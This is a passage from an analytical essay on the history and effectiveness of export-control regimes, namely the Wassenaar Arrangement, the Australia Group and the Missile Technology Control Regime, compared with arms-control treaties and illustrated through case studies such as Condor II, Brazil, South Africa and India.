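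The deadlock lasted until June 1995, when Russia promised to make no new weapons contracts with Iran. The Wassenaar Arrangement's official history records that Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia joined the talks as participating states in September. Twenty-eight governments agreed on 19 December to establish the arrangement.

The first plenary meeting, in Vienna in April 1996, broke down over when a member had to tell the others that it had approved a sale one of them had refused. Most delegations wanted to hear when the government issued the licence, while Russia preferred to wait until the sale was complete. The United States would not set up the secretariat until Russia gave way, and one delegate said they could not accept "a sham of an organization". France and Germany also resisted naming Iran and Iraq as targets.

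By the time delegates met again on 11 July, Engering had stepped aside in frustration and there was a feeling that another deadlock could end the project. Russia accepted the April text. The 33 governments now taking part approved the founding document and decided to apply the new lists from 1 November. They still could not agree on who should run the secretariat.

Only half of the members submitted data on dual-use transfers in a voluntary exchange that September, and several had yet to pass the necessary legislation. Lipson reports that participation was substantially better by the next exchange, in March 1997, so 31 months, if anything, slightly understates how long it took to get a working system.

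### Where the time is saved

Supplier groups save time most reliably after negotiations end. A treaty must wait for enough states to ratify it, which took 20 months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, almost three years for the Biological Weapons Convention and more than four for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical convention's terms prevented it from taking effect until at least two years after it opened for signature. By contrast, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list took effect nine months after members adopted it, and Wassenaar's lists less than eleven months after the December 1995 agreement.

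An informal agreement works only if governments already have the legal power to control the goods. Davis said in January 1996 that most items on the new Wassenaar lists already needed an American licence. The missile regime's restrictions were, in Ozga's words, "virtually identical" to existing American ones, so the United States was asking the other six governments to accept rules it already applied. By contrast, Britain took about two years to control inverters after learning of Pakistan's interest in them, even though it needed no other country's consent.

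The small number of parties seems to matter less than theory suggests. Lipson notes the standard view that agreement becomes harder as numbers grow, but the seven missile suppliers took longer to agree on a list than the 28 founders of Wassenaar. Wassenaar's worst delays came from a dispute between Russia and the United States, which would have been just as hard to settle in a group of seven. Some treaties also start with very few parties. The United States and the Soviet Union settled much of the text of both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the biological convention before bringing in other states.

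Verification probably explains more. Both conventions are treaties, but the chemical one took more than four times as long to negotiate as the biological one. The biological convention has no inspectors, while the chemical convention's negotiators had to decide who could enter private chemical plants, at what notice, and how to protect commercial secrets. Inspection cannot account for the whole difference, because the United States had also renounced biological weapons in 1969, which removed an obstacle that the chemical talks still faced. Still, a treaty without verification can be negotiated about as quickly as a supplier group forms, though ratification may then add time.

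Governments may prefer informal groups for reasons other than speed. Vann Van Diepen, a former US official, writes in his foreword to Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), a first-hand history of the missile talks, that future arrangements are much more likely to be non-binding coalitions than formal treaties. If he is right, the realistic alternative to a supplier group will often be no agreement at all, so comparing the group's pace with that of past treaties will understate what it contributes.

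### Whether the groups are quick because they promise less

One objection is that a group can agree quickly because its members give up very little. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, the *Initial Elements*, supports this. It leaves every sale to the exporting state's discretion. Its main text says participants will control everything on the dual-use list, but a footnote weakens this by adding that France and Russia view the list as a "reference list" to help in selecting goods.

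Wassenaar's negotiators also reached agreement partly by dropping the stronger proposals. The United States wanted members to announce arms transfers in advance and to focus their information exchange on unstable regions. Davis admitted that only her government had supported advance notice and that others would not single out regions or countries. She said the agreement fell short of American goals "in some important areas".

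The nuclear group is a better test because most of the original suppliers were present for both the weak promise and the strong one. Within 18 months of India's nuclear test, they agreed on safeguards for the goods they sold. They did not agree on full-scope safeguards until April 1992, almost 215 months after the test. The objection is largely right about what suppliers promise one another, which is a reason not to compare the 18 months with the time needed for a treaty that has inspectors.

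However, a modest promise does not guarantee a quick agreement. The seven governments took more than four years to announce the missile guidelines, even though the guidelines left licensing decisions to each government. The five powers discussing arms for the Middle East never reached an agreement. Treaties can also be modest. The biological convention, for example, has no inspectors.

Governments promise little to one another in a supplier group, but a national licensing rule is binding law for the firms under it. The controls of April 1984 applied to chemical companies before the governments concerned had first met jointly. When the aim is to stop a particular shipment next month, national law may matter more than the strength of any international promise. But it does little about a rival supplier whose government has no such rule, and the weakness of the common commitment matters a great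 deal in that case.

Founders often defend a weak agreement as something to build on. Davis described Wassenaar as an initial framework, and the nuclear group did eventually adopt the stronger conditions it had put off. But Wassenaar's first attempt to strengthen its rules, in December 1999, was blocked. The United States proposed wider reporting and a rule forbidding members to sell what another member had refused to sell. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russian and Ukrainian delegates blocked the changes, which needed every member's consent under the consensus rule that had helped bring the founders together.

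## The Australia Group before and after the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Australia Group began coordinating controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons in 1985, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons, took effect in 1997. The two cover many of the same chemicals, and every member of the group has joined the convention. The chemical case is useful for examining what kind of stopgap a supplier group is, because governments eventually filled the gap with a treaty.

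A supplier group can be a stopgap in three senses. It is a bridge if its members lift their controls once a treaty is working. It is a supplement if the controls stay in place and do something the treaty does not. It is a substitute if having export controls makes governments feel less need to negotiate or join a treaty. In 1992 the members of the Australia Group promised something close to a bridge, but they kept their controls as a supplement to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

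### Iraq's purchases and the first list

In March 1984 UN specialists reported that Iraq had used mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun against Iranian forces. Iraq made its mustard gas from thiodiglycol, which the textile industry then used heavily, according to IDSA's *Four Decades of the Australia Group* (2025), a commentary from an Indian defence institute. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but did not regulate sales of their ingredients. Iraq had bought much of what it needed through ordinary trade, including from West German firms.

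The export controls that several governments introduced that April differed in scope and in how officials applied them. The Australia Group's *History* page records that attempts to evade them soon came to light. In April 1985 Australia proposed that the governments with controls meet, and 15 of them and the European Commission met in Brussels that June.

Accounts differ on how much the Brussels meeting achieved. The group's history mentions only that participants agreed it was worth exploring how to make existing controls more effective. According to a chronology from the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the meeting produced a core list of five chemicals. If the chronology is right, the group had a common list 15 months after the UN finding.

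The members also drew up a warning list, which required no licences. Governments gave it to their chemical companies and asked them to report suspicious orders. It had 35 chemicals by May 1986 and 50 by May 1989. The core list grew much more slowly, reaching 13 in December 1990. The members did not agree to control all 50 precursors until May 1991, three months after the Gulf War. They raised the number to 54 in June 1992.

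For its first six years, the group relied largely on companies to report orders for most of the chemicals that worried it. Some members went further on their own, and Japan was controlling 50 chemicals by May 1989. But the common licensing list did not reach 50 until 86 months after the UN finding, only 20 months before the convention opened for signature.

The Australia Group's background paper concedes that nobody can establish the effect of the controls in absolute terms. It claims that they cut off some sources of supply and forced some buyers to use less efficient production routes, but it names no country where this happened.

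### Biological items

The American chronology shows that the group's members put biology on their agenda in December 1989 and adopted guidelines in June 1990, before Iraq invaded Kuwait. The move is usually traced to Iraq's biological weapons programme, but UN inspectors exposed that programme only after the Gulf War. The war probably sped up the work, as it did for chemicals. The first control list, published in 1992, had 18 bacteria, four rickettsiae (bacteria that live inside cells), 25 viruses and 14 toxins, according to Nayan's *Australia Group* (2008). Members finished a package of controls on agents and equipment in June 1993 and revised their lists in October 1995 after further revelations about Iraq.

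The Australia Group's biological controls were a supplement to a ban from the start, rather than a stopgap until one was agreed, because the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force since 1975. Article III of the convention forbids its parties to help anyone acquire biological weapons, but the treaty has no list of organisms or equipment for customs officers to consult. The group's lists supplied that detail.

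### What the chemical convention asks of traders

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives exporting governments two sets of duties that can conflict. Under Article I, a party must never make or transfer chemical weapons, or help anyone else in any way to do what the treaty bans. Article VI requires it to ensure that all toxic chemicals and their precursors, including those the treaty does not list, are transferred only for permitted purposes.

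The listed chemicals fall into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapon agents and their closest precursors, which have very limited legitimate uses. According to a guide from Australia's foreign affairs department, DFAT, Schedule 2 chemicals have no large-scale industrial use but may have smaller ones. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in inks. Schedule 3 chemicals have large-scale uses. Phosgene, a choking agent in the First World War, is now used to make plastics.

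The schedules also determine the rules on trade with states outside the treaty. For the first three years after the convention took effect in April 1997, a party selling a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical to such a state had to obtain an end-use certificate. Since then, the convention has banned trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties, while Schedule 3 exports to them still need the certificate. These rules put pressure on states to join, but few are left outside. Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* reports that four UN-recognised states have not ratified.

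Article XI covers trade between parties and says that the convention should not hamper their economic or technological development. Parties must not maintain restrictions among themselves that impede peaceful trade in chemicals and are incompatible with their obligations under the convention. They must also review their national rules on the chemical trade to make them consistent with the convention's object and purpose.

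The dispute over the Australia Group is largely about what the word "incompatible" means. A government that reads Article I as a duty to check where its chemicals go sees an export licence as a way of obeying the treaty, while a party whose factory has lost an order sees the same licence as a restriction that Article XI forbids. Negotiators knew that Article XI was contentious. In February 1992 China's delegate named it among the major unresolved issues, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the 614th Plenary Meeting* (1992).

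### The pledge of August 1992

On 6 August 1992, the group's members made a joint statement to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which was close to finishing its negotiations on the convention. Their main promise was to review their restrictions on chemicals and equipment "with the aim of removing such measures for the benefit of States Parties" that fully complied with the convention, as quoted in *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a September 1993 editorial in the Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin.

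The quoted passage came close to promising that the controls would be a stopgap, but it set the major condition that a country be in full compliance with the treaty. It does not say who would judge compliance. If the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, made that decision, a clean inspection record might be enough to end the controls. If each exporter decided for itself, the promise would change little for a country that exporters already distrusted.

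The timing suggests that the members wanted to ease the dispute over Article XI and help finish the treaty. If so, the group had made the treaty harder to conclude, at least for a while, and its members responded by promising to loosen trade restrictions later.

The commitment soon began to sound weaker. In November 1992 a British minister, Douglas Hogg, told parliament that the group had undertaken to review its work "to ensure consistency" with the convention, and that Britain would seek to maintain effective controls (Hansard, 1992). A government can make its controls consistent with a treaty without removing any of them. In December, before the chemical convention had even opened for signature, the members agreed that the group had a "continuing role" in support of both the chemical and biological weapons conventions. In June 1993 they adopted the no-undercut policy, which made it harder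 for a buyer to evade their refusals.

After a meeting in Paris, the Australia Group (1994) reaffirmed the pledge in its August 1992 declaration, and it did so again in 1995. The members also looked for ways to streamline licensing for legitimate trade. But by October 1996, with the convention about to take effect, the Australia Group (1996) was describing export controls as "an essential practical means" of fulfilling it. The two statements from that meeting refer to earlier expressions of support for the treaty but do not mention the 1992 declaration by name.

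One later concession did depend on treaty membership. At the October 2000 plenary, members agreed to let parties to the convention receive certain medical, diagnostic and food-testing kits without a licence, even if the kits contained small amounts of controlled chemicals from Schedules 2 and 3. The US Bureau of Export Administration wrote this into American rules. This very small change was the type of relaxation the pledge had described.

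By then terrorism had given the members another reason to keep the controls. They had begun to discuss chemical and biological terrorism in October 1995, months after the sarin attack on the Tokyo underground, and they gave it much more attention after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters. A treaty obliges governments to police their own territory, but inspections of declared factories will not find a small group ordering chemicals through a front company.

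### Whether the controls lowered the pressure for a treaty

Little in the members' conduct suggests that the group was a substitute for the convention. They kept negotiating after they had their controls, and all of them signed the convention when it opened in January 1993. By October 1996, 24 of the group's 30 countries had ratified it, accounting for more than a third of the 64 ratifications worldwide. One more ratification was needed to start the countdown to entry into force.

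Australia also worked on both the export controls and the convention. It chaired the supplier group throughout the last years of the treaty talks, and *The Australia Group at 40*, an admiring article, credits the Australian scientist Bob Mathews with drafting the convention's technical annexes, including the schedules of chemicals. Australia would probably not have put so much effort into a treaty with inspectors if it had thought the controls were good enough.

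Nobody can know how hard the same governments would have pushed for the convention without the Australia Group. More than half of the convention's negotiation took place after the Brussels meeting. The group's members maintain that they recognised "from the outset" that licensing was no substitute for the treaties. That claim is easy to make in retrospect, but their record of signing and ratifying the treaties is consistent with it.

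### How far the two lists overlap

The Australia Group's controls do more than repeat the convention's schedules; otherwise, the case for keeping them would be weak. Its *Export Control List* (2025) has 91 precursors and shows the treaty schedule, if any, for each. Entries 1 to 54 appear to be those agreed by 1992, since the numbering seems to follow the order of addition. For example, members added diethylamine, number 64, in 2015, according to the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

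| Status under the convention | Entries 1–54 | Entries 55–91 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Schedule 2 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Schedule 3 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| No schedule shown | 20 | 31 | 51 |
| Total | 54 | 37 | 91 |

More than half of the precursors on the Australia Group's control list are not covered by the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The proportion is much higher among precursors added later. Counting entries does not establish which list is broader, because the treaty often defines whole families of chemicals. One entry in Schedule 2, for example, covers most chemicals in which a phosphorus atom is bonded to a single methyl, ethyl or propyl group, including many that the Australia Group lists separately.

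The unscheduled chemicals include sodium fluoride, sodium cyanide, hydrogen fluoride and dimethylamine, all of which have large ordinary markets. The treaty probably leaves them out because its schedules serve a different purpose from the group's licensing list. The schedules determine what factories must declare and where inspectors may look, so adding a common chemical would create work for producers across the world, including those that never export. A licensing list affects only sales abroad, and it can cover near-equivalents with little extra work. For example, the group controls both triethanolamine, which is in Schedule 3, and its hydrochloride salt, which is in none of the schedules.

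The Australia Group's list of 91 precursors and the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules overlap only in part. The schedules cover finished toxic chemicals as well as precursors. Chloropicrin, a fumigant that armies once used as a choking agent, is in Schedule 3 but not on the group's list.

The response to Novichok, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed, shows the two lists working together. In March 2018 attackers used one of these agents in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. None of the treaty's schedules named the Novichok agents. In November 2019 the convention's parties agreed to add them to Schedule 1, and Australia's DFAT gives 7 June 2020 as the date when the country would begin regulating them. (Its list dates the parties' decision to 2017, which must be a slip, since that was before the attack.)

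In February 2020 the Australia Group added more than 20 precursors for these agents to its controls, none of which is listed in the treaty's schedules. The United States put the change into its own regulations on 17 June 2020, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020) records. The additions were a useful supplement to the treaty, which had already dealt with the agents themselves.

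In this episode, though, the treaty's parties acted faster than the supplier group. They reached their decision about three months before the group did, and their change took effect ten days before the American rule. A treaty with a working amendment procedure may be no slower than an informal group whose members must each rewrite their regulations.

### The case for dissolving the group

Iran, India and Cuba were among the countries that argued the group should have dissolved once the convention was in place. They reasoned that a party to the treaty gives up chemical weapons, declares its industry and lets inspectors in, and in return expects to buy chemicals and equipment for peaceful purposes like any other party. In their view, exporters who refuse an order because of their own suspicions withhold part of what the buyer was promised, and replace the treaty's procedures for investigating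 suspected violations with their own judgement.

The argument had some support beyond the countries that faced refusals. The 1993 editorial also described the group as "only a stop-gap" compared with a convention of global scope and far-reaching verification. It argued that if the convention created enough confidence that no party was seeking chemical weapons, governments could drop measures that inhibited trade and only monitor it. It also warned that a group with hardly any members outside the West would seem discriminatory even to states in full compliance.

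In 2008 Nayan, an Indian analyst, objected more sharply that the group had "always searched for legitimacy" and had found one rationale after another, from Iraq to terrorism. He wrote that the chemical convention had put the group's existence in question, and that much of the world was unconvinced by the argument that a small group could control items beyond the treaty's list. He did not expect the group to disband, but he wanted its members to put more of their effort into the OPCW and the two conventions.

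The members replied at the 1994 meeting that some countries still had active weapons programmes, and that a government that let its companies supply one would be giving it tacit support. They argued that licensing therefore carried out the Article I duty never to assist such programmes. They also considered it consistent with Article XI, because it targeted only activities the convention banned.

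This reply is a strong defence of national licensing. Article VI requires governments to control the purpose of transfers even for unscheduled chemicals, which seems hard to do without some power to examine and stop exports. If the group dissolved, governments would still have that duty and would go on refusing licences, probably with less consistency across countries.

The Article I argument is weaker as a defence of how the group handled its own pledge. Article I does not require exporters to coordinate in a body that chooses its members by consensus, and an obligation to prevent assistance does not explain what happened to the review promised in 1992. Members could answer that they never owed relief to countries that broke the treaty, but a country that believed itself compliant still needed a way to prove it and have the restrictions lifted. The group's public statements from the 1990s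 describe no such procedure.

Syria's case shows more clearly the value of the condition about full compliance. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under heavy international pressure, declared a stockpile and accepted its destruction. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW gained new access, and in May 2026 its director-general reported a significant discovery of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment. Suppliers that had dropped their controls because Syria was a party would have relied on a false declaration. The case shows that membership alone is poor evidence of compliance, but not that every refusal to supply a treaty party is justified.

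### Forty years on

India, one of the most important critics outside the group, joined it in 2018. What that proves depends on why India joined. It may have come to accept the members' reading of Article XI, or it may have decided that membership was worth more than protesting. The two Indian commentaries, both from the same institute, show the change. Nayan questioned the group's reason for existing, while the commentary published in 2025 calls it "an indispensable mechanism".

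The group's members still have to defend it at the OPCW. *Statement by H.E. Dr Gregory French*, Australia's address to the convention's 29th annual conference, presented export controls as part of the country's commitment to implementing Article XI. In July, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (2025) told the OPCW's Executive Council that the group supported the convention by harmonising controls, and that they were committed to legitimate trade in scheduled chemicals.

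That same month, members met in Sydney for the group's 40th anniversary. According to the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2025), they agreed to add new items to the control lists. They also expressed grave concern about the alleged use of chloropicrin against Ukraine, a member, and urged all countries to control its export strictly. Chloropicrin was already in Schedule 3 of the convention, so members were asking countries to apply the treaty's purpose more firmly rather than to go beyond its list.

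The next plenary took place in Paris from 8 to 12 June 2026. The Australia Group (2026) repeated the call on chloropicrin and discussed weapons activities involving Russia, Iran and North Korea. Russia and Iran are parties to the chemical convention, so its ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties does not apply to them. For sales to those two countries, exporters must rely on their general duties under Articles I and VI, and the group's controls cover exports that the convention's trade rules do not.

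Membership has not grown since India joined, but two more countries have formally declared that they will follow the group's rules without becoming members. Albania did so in May 2025 and Montenegro later, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. The members encouraged others to follow. They also endorsed work on compliance and verification for the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and which the group's controls still operate alongside. The group's 2025 and 2026 statements do not mention lifting controls for states that comply with the chemical convention.

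## The Missile Technology Control Regime and its record against missile programmes

The nuclear and chemical supplier groups each work alongside a treaty, but no worldwide treaty bans missiles. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, has pointed out that efforts to stop their spread have depended on restricting supply. The Missile Technology Control Regime is therefore a good test of delay by denial, the idea that refusing a government parts and know-how will slow its weapons programme even if it cannot stop it. Several governments gave up missile programmes after the regime began in 1987, but it is hard to say how many did so because suppliers had refused to sell to them.

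### Rockets bought in parts

The Soviet Union sold complete Scud-B missiles to Arab states in the 1970s, but American officials worried more about countries that were learning to build their own. According to Ozga, they were alarmed when South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and a formerly German firm tested a rocket in Libya in 1981. India's 1980 space launch added to the concern. In *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, a history of the regime's first decade, Bowen (1997) names Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India as the main worries. Officials suspected that each had a military nuclear programme as well as its civilian one.

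All five needed components, know-how and machinery from a few mostly industrialised countries, which therefore had a chance to slow them down. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned in its report for 1980 that a buyer could acquire American missile technology "component by component" through ordinary commercial licences, ostensibly for civilian use.

President Reagan's directive of November 1982 defined a nuclear-capable missile as an unmanned vehicle, with a rocket or an air-breathing engine, that could reasonably be modified to carry a nuclear warhead "beyond an immediate tactical area". It set no numerical limit. Officials were to block exports that would help a foreign strategic missile programme. They could generally approve dual-use equipment if it had a clear civil use and would be of marginal benefit to a missile at most. They also had to check whether the buyer could get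 the item or an adequate substitute from another country and, if so, raise the matter with that supplier. The president could exempt friends and allies, and the directive gave Britain as an example.

### Eighteen months over space rockets

The directive also warned that a government could develop a missile through "an ostensibly civil space launch vehicle program". According to Bowen, the United States needed some 18 months to persuade all six of its partners that controls on missiles would not work without controls on space rockets.

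The technical argument was strong because a satellite launcher and a long-range missile use much the same engines, stages and guidance. Sokolski (1993), a Pentagon official who negotiated over such rockets, claims in *Ending South Africa's Rocket Program* that a launcher could be set on an attack trajectory within hours. That seems too quick for a country without a tested warhead, because the warhead has to survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere. US intelligence analysts judged in a 1995 estimate that turning a launcher into an intercontinental missile would be roughly as hard as building the missile from scratch, although congressional auditors complained that the estimate had presented assumptions like this one as facts.

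The partners objected that they would have to license ordinary industrial goods as well as munitions, offend developing countries that wanted space programmes, and perhaps damage joint ventures with non-members. To try to satisfy both sides, the governments promised in the published guidelines not to impede national space programmes or international cooperation "as long as such programs could not contribute to nuclear weapons delivery systems". Since almost any space rocket could contribute to such a system, a government could read this as permitting most sales, as France later did, or hardly any, as the United States did.

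The regime did not cover crewed aircraft, which can also deliver a nuclear bomb. When the seven governments announced it, an American official explained that missiles offered far more speed and surprise than aircraft. He added that comparable controls were not feasible for an aircraft market that was decades old and worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Denying a country missiles therefore made nuclear delivery harder but did not prevent it.

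### Three hundred kilometres and 500 kilograms

The negotiators replaced the directive's general definition with the regime's threshold of a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range. They estimated that 500 kilograms was the weight of the lightest warhead a new nuclear state could build. The range matched distances in the most compact regions where such a state might use one, especially the Middle East.

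Both figures are open to question. The security scholar Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu writes in *Looking Back*, an Arms Control Today article for the regime's twentieth anniversary, that a first nuclear warhead would probably weigh closer to 1,000 kilograms, so 500 kilograms left a margin of safety. The range limit seems to have been chosen partly for convenience. About a dozen countries already had Soviet Scuds in 1987, and the Scud-B's range was usually given as 280 kilometres, just under the limit. Karp writes in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, a review of the regime after 25 years, that the negotiators had given up on stopping the Scud's spread and designed the rules to avoid confronting it.

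The strong presumption of refusal applies to Category I, which includes complete systems above the threshold as well as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Governments may approve these exports only on "rare occasions", when the buyer's government gives binding assurances about the end use, and they may never approve the export of factories. Officials decide case by case on Category II, which covers parts and materials from which a country could build its own missile, such as propellants, structural materials and flight instruments.

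Chemical and biological warheads can weigh much less than 500 kilograms. In January 1993 the members therefore extended the presumption of refusal to missiles of any range and payload if the supplier judged that the buyer meant to use them to deliver weapons of mass destruction. This closed a gap in the rules, but licensing officers now had to judge a buyer's intentions, which are harder to establish than a missile's size.

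### A lighter warhead on the M-11

China developed the M-11 missile for export with a stated range of 280 kilometres, apparently just outside Category I. The United States argued that it belonged in that category, because a missile's range depends on the weight of its warhead.

A short-range ballistic missile burns its fuel early in the flight and coasts the rest of the way, so its range depends mostly on its speed when the engine stops. If we ignore air resistance and the distance covered while the engine burns, the longest range is v²/g, where v is that speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The speed is u × ln(m₀/m₁), where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the missile's mass at launch and m₁ is its mass once the fuel has gone. For a given engine, range is therefore proportional to the square of ln(m₀/m₁). A lighter warhead reduces both masses by the same amount, which raises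 their ratio and therefore the range.

A hypothetical missile has 2,500 kilograms of fuel, a casing and motor of 700 kilograms, and a warhead of 800 kilograms (these are not the M-11's figures). Its mass ratio is 4,000 to 1,500, and its assumed range is 280 kilometres. With a 700-kilogram warhead, the ratio becomes 3,900 to 1,400 and the range rises to about 305 kilometres. With a 500-kilogram warhead, the range is about 370 kilometres. The rocket itself is the same in each case, and its maker could truthfully advertise its range as 280 kilometres.

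American officials made this argument about the M-11, saying that with a smaller warhead it could fly more than 300 kilometres and still carry more than 500 kilograms. China's leaders at first disputed that it exceeded the limits. In 1994 they accepted the principle of "inherent capability", under which a missile is covered if it could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, whatever range and payload its maker has advertised or demonstrated. In the same negotiation, the United States agreed to lift sanctions it had imposed over M-11 sales to Pakistan.

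The principle makes the threshold harder to evade, but it requires officials to know or estimate a foreign missile's masses and engine performance. It probably also brings the Scud-B under the regime's rules, which would explain why Bowen counts North Korea's Scud sales as violations even though the negotiators had tried to exclude that missile.

### Condor II

To attribute a delay in a missile programme to export denials, we would need the programme's schedule from before the denials began, a record of which parts it could not buy, and the time it lost finding substitutes. We would also have to allow for other changes, since several things usually changed at once in the programmes that ended.

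Argentina's Condor II was officially a rocket for launching satellites, with a projected range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres. Iraq was paying for part of it, and in July 1988 American intelligence found that the aim was to give Iraq and Egypt 200 missiles each. Many of the suppliers were West European firms, some from countries that had just joined the regime and others from Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined.

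The members gave Condor priority at their first policy meeting, in September 1988, but the embargo on it had many gaps in its early years. The members tried to repair their controls, and when they compared their national lists, they found that they were not consistently controlling the same items. In the United States, a Pentagon official said in January 1989 that he had spent two years failing to persuade the Commerce Department to control mixers for rocket propellant.

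Argentina announced the end of the project in 1990. Bowen attributes this largely to the embargo and American diplomatic pressure. The Nuclear Threat Initiative dates the programme's final end to 1993 and gives more weight to money. It says the breakdown of the funding arrangement, along with the new regime, impeded the flow of cash and expertise. It also says the United States transferred computer and nuclear technology in exchange for ending the programme. Sokolski lists private American investment and several older jet fighters as further inducements. These incentives were aimed at a civilian government that had to rein in its own military.

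Egypt and Iraq had their own reasons to leave the Condor programme. According to Arms Control Today, about $2 billion a year in American aid and a cold peace with Israel influenced Egypt. Iraq left to pursue an ambitious missile programme at home, and it took a war and years of UN inspections to dismantle it. The collapse of Condor may therefore have delayed Argentina and Egypt much longer than Iraq, the country that alarmed Western governments most.

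These causes are also hard to separate because one may have produced another. Iraq may have stopped paying because suppliers' refusal to sell parts had delayed the project, in which case the shortage of money was partly a result of denial, or because it preferred to build missiles at home. The project's payment records and Iraq's reasons for leaving would help decide between these explanations. Most likely, denial made Condor slower and more expensive, and American offers then gave a civilian government good reasons to abandon it.

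### Brazil

Brazil had used its civilian rocket work to develop two families of military missiles, and it sold weapons to Iran and Iraq. The United States persuaded France not to approve a transfer of rocket-engine technology to Brazil, although France considered such sales compatible with the guidelines. By January 1993 the embargo had severely restricted Brazil's access to the technology it needed for those missiles and for its satellite launcher, the VLS, although Brazil had reportedly obtained some guidance technology on the black market.

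American policy was not entirely consistent. Brazil sent seven rocket casings to the United States for heat treatment, which strengthens the metal. The Pentagon considered the work a violation of policy, but the State Department got the casings returned to Brazil. It argued that cancelling the licence altogether would weaken President Collor, who favoured non-proliferation.

According to Bowen, the embargo brought the VLS rocket to a virtual standstill by cutting off investment as well as technology and expertise. In September 1993 the Clinton administration stopped requiring new members to give up civilian rockets, and when Brazil joined the regime in 1995, it kept the VLS and became eligible to buy space technology from other members. Yet Graham and Mistry (2006), in *Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation*, record that Brazil had made two launch attempts, both of which failed. This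 suggests that refused parts were not the only obstacle. Years of isolation may have done lasting damage, or Brazil may have lacked the money and engineers to succeed even with imports. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what Brazil bought after 1995 and what caused the failures.

The regime had more success against military missiles. Ozga credits it with the cancellation of two Brazilian systems, and Brazil abandoned its offensive programmes before joining. Access to foreign technology had become a reward for abandoning such programmes. Critics in the United States complained that the regime was turning into a "missile supermarket", since a country could join to buy parts for larger rockets. That danger was real, but access was a valuable reward only because members had previously refused to sell.

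### South Africa

Export controls had already failed to keep missile technology out of South Africa by the time the United States imposed sanctions in September 1991. Israeli officials admitted having exported Jericho I missiles to South Africa, which was developing a space rocket. The United States acted under a law that Congress had passed in November 1990 to punish companies and other entities that traded in missile technology against the regime's rules.

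Sokolski gives an insider's account of what happened next. State Department officials expected the sanctions to have little effect, because American exports to South Africa were already under embargo over apartheid. But President de Klerk called President Bush within 48 hours to protest. Bush had not known about the decision and was annoyed, since he was trying to get other sanctions on South Africa lifted. A senior State Department official then offered to withdraw the new sanctions if South Africa kept only a peaceful space rocket, accepted inspections and followed the regime's export rules.

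Sokolski and others in Washington thought inspectors could never detect a switch to military use in time, and got the offer changed. At talks in Cape Town, the Americans told the South Africans that sanctions would end only if South Africa stopped importing missile technology and followed the regime's export guidelines. The United States would support South Africa's membership only if it gave up the space rocket.

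The Americans also argued that the rocket would never make money. The Pentagon had commissioned a study from RAND, an American research organisation, which found that the launch market was too small for a newcomer to recover its costs. Over dinner, Pik Botha, the foreign minister, asked what South Africa would get for giving up the rocket. Sokolski replied that doing so could free up to a billion dollars and more than 1,000 engineers already committed to the project. Members of parliament at the table said they had been told that the rocket would be profitable.

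The government stopped its subsidies and told the project's directors to find customers. They spent a year looking in Europe with almost no success. Meanwhile, International Monetary Fund officials indicated that they would have difficulty approving new loans if the government kept paying for the rocket. Botha announced the end of the project on 30 June 1993, and South Africa joined the regime in 1995.

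Sokolski calls the outcome a direct result of American efforts, but he conducted those efforts himself, and his account contains other explanations. White rule was ending, the economy was shrinking, and the next government would need billions for housing and schools. The missile programme was losing money and might not have survived these changes anyway. The regime supplied the legal standard for the sanctions and a membership worth having, but his account includes almost no cases of suppliers refusing to sell parts. The main exception is Israel, which Washington persuaded to end its missile work with South Africa by threatening Israeli firms with sanctions and lost American business. To estimate the effect of that cut-off, we would need to know how much the South Africans could build without Israeli help.

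### India's cryogenic engines

India wanted cryogenic engines, which burn very cold liquefied gases and are useful for lifting heavy satellites. Under American pressure, France had declined to transfer rocket-engine technology to India. In November 1990 the Soviet space agency agreed to supply engines and the means to make them, five months after the Soviet Union promised to follow the regime's guidelines. Moscow considered the sale consistent with its promise, but Washington called it a clear violation.

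US sanctions on the Russian and Indian organisations did not end the deal. The United States also made Russia's entry into the satellite-launch market and its part in the international space station depend on a settlement. In 1993 Russia agreed to deliver the engines without the production technology and to abide by the guidelines, and it signed an agreement that let it into the launch market. Diplomacy and money brought about the denial by influencing the seller rather than the buyer. The denial was incomplete, however. Bowen reports that Russia kept transferring engine technology in 1993 after promising to stop, and had reportedly completed 60 to 80 per cent of the transfers.

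Any delay the dispute caused to India's space launcher is weak evidence that it also delayed the Agni, India's main long-range missile. Liquid hydrogen, the usual cryogenic fuel, boils away unless it is kept extremely cold, so it suits a scheduled satellite launch much better than a missile that must stand ready to fire.

Bowen nevertheless maintains that India's missile programme would have progressed much further by 1997 without the embargo. He explains that India coped better than most because it had started before the regime existed, had used Western technology while it was available, and then developed much of what it could no longer buy. India first tested the Agni in 1989, and by 2012 it was working on the Agni-5, with a range of about 5,000 kilometres. It joined the regime in 2016 without having to give up its missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology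 Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*.

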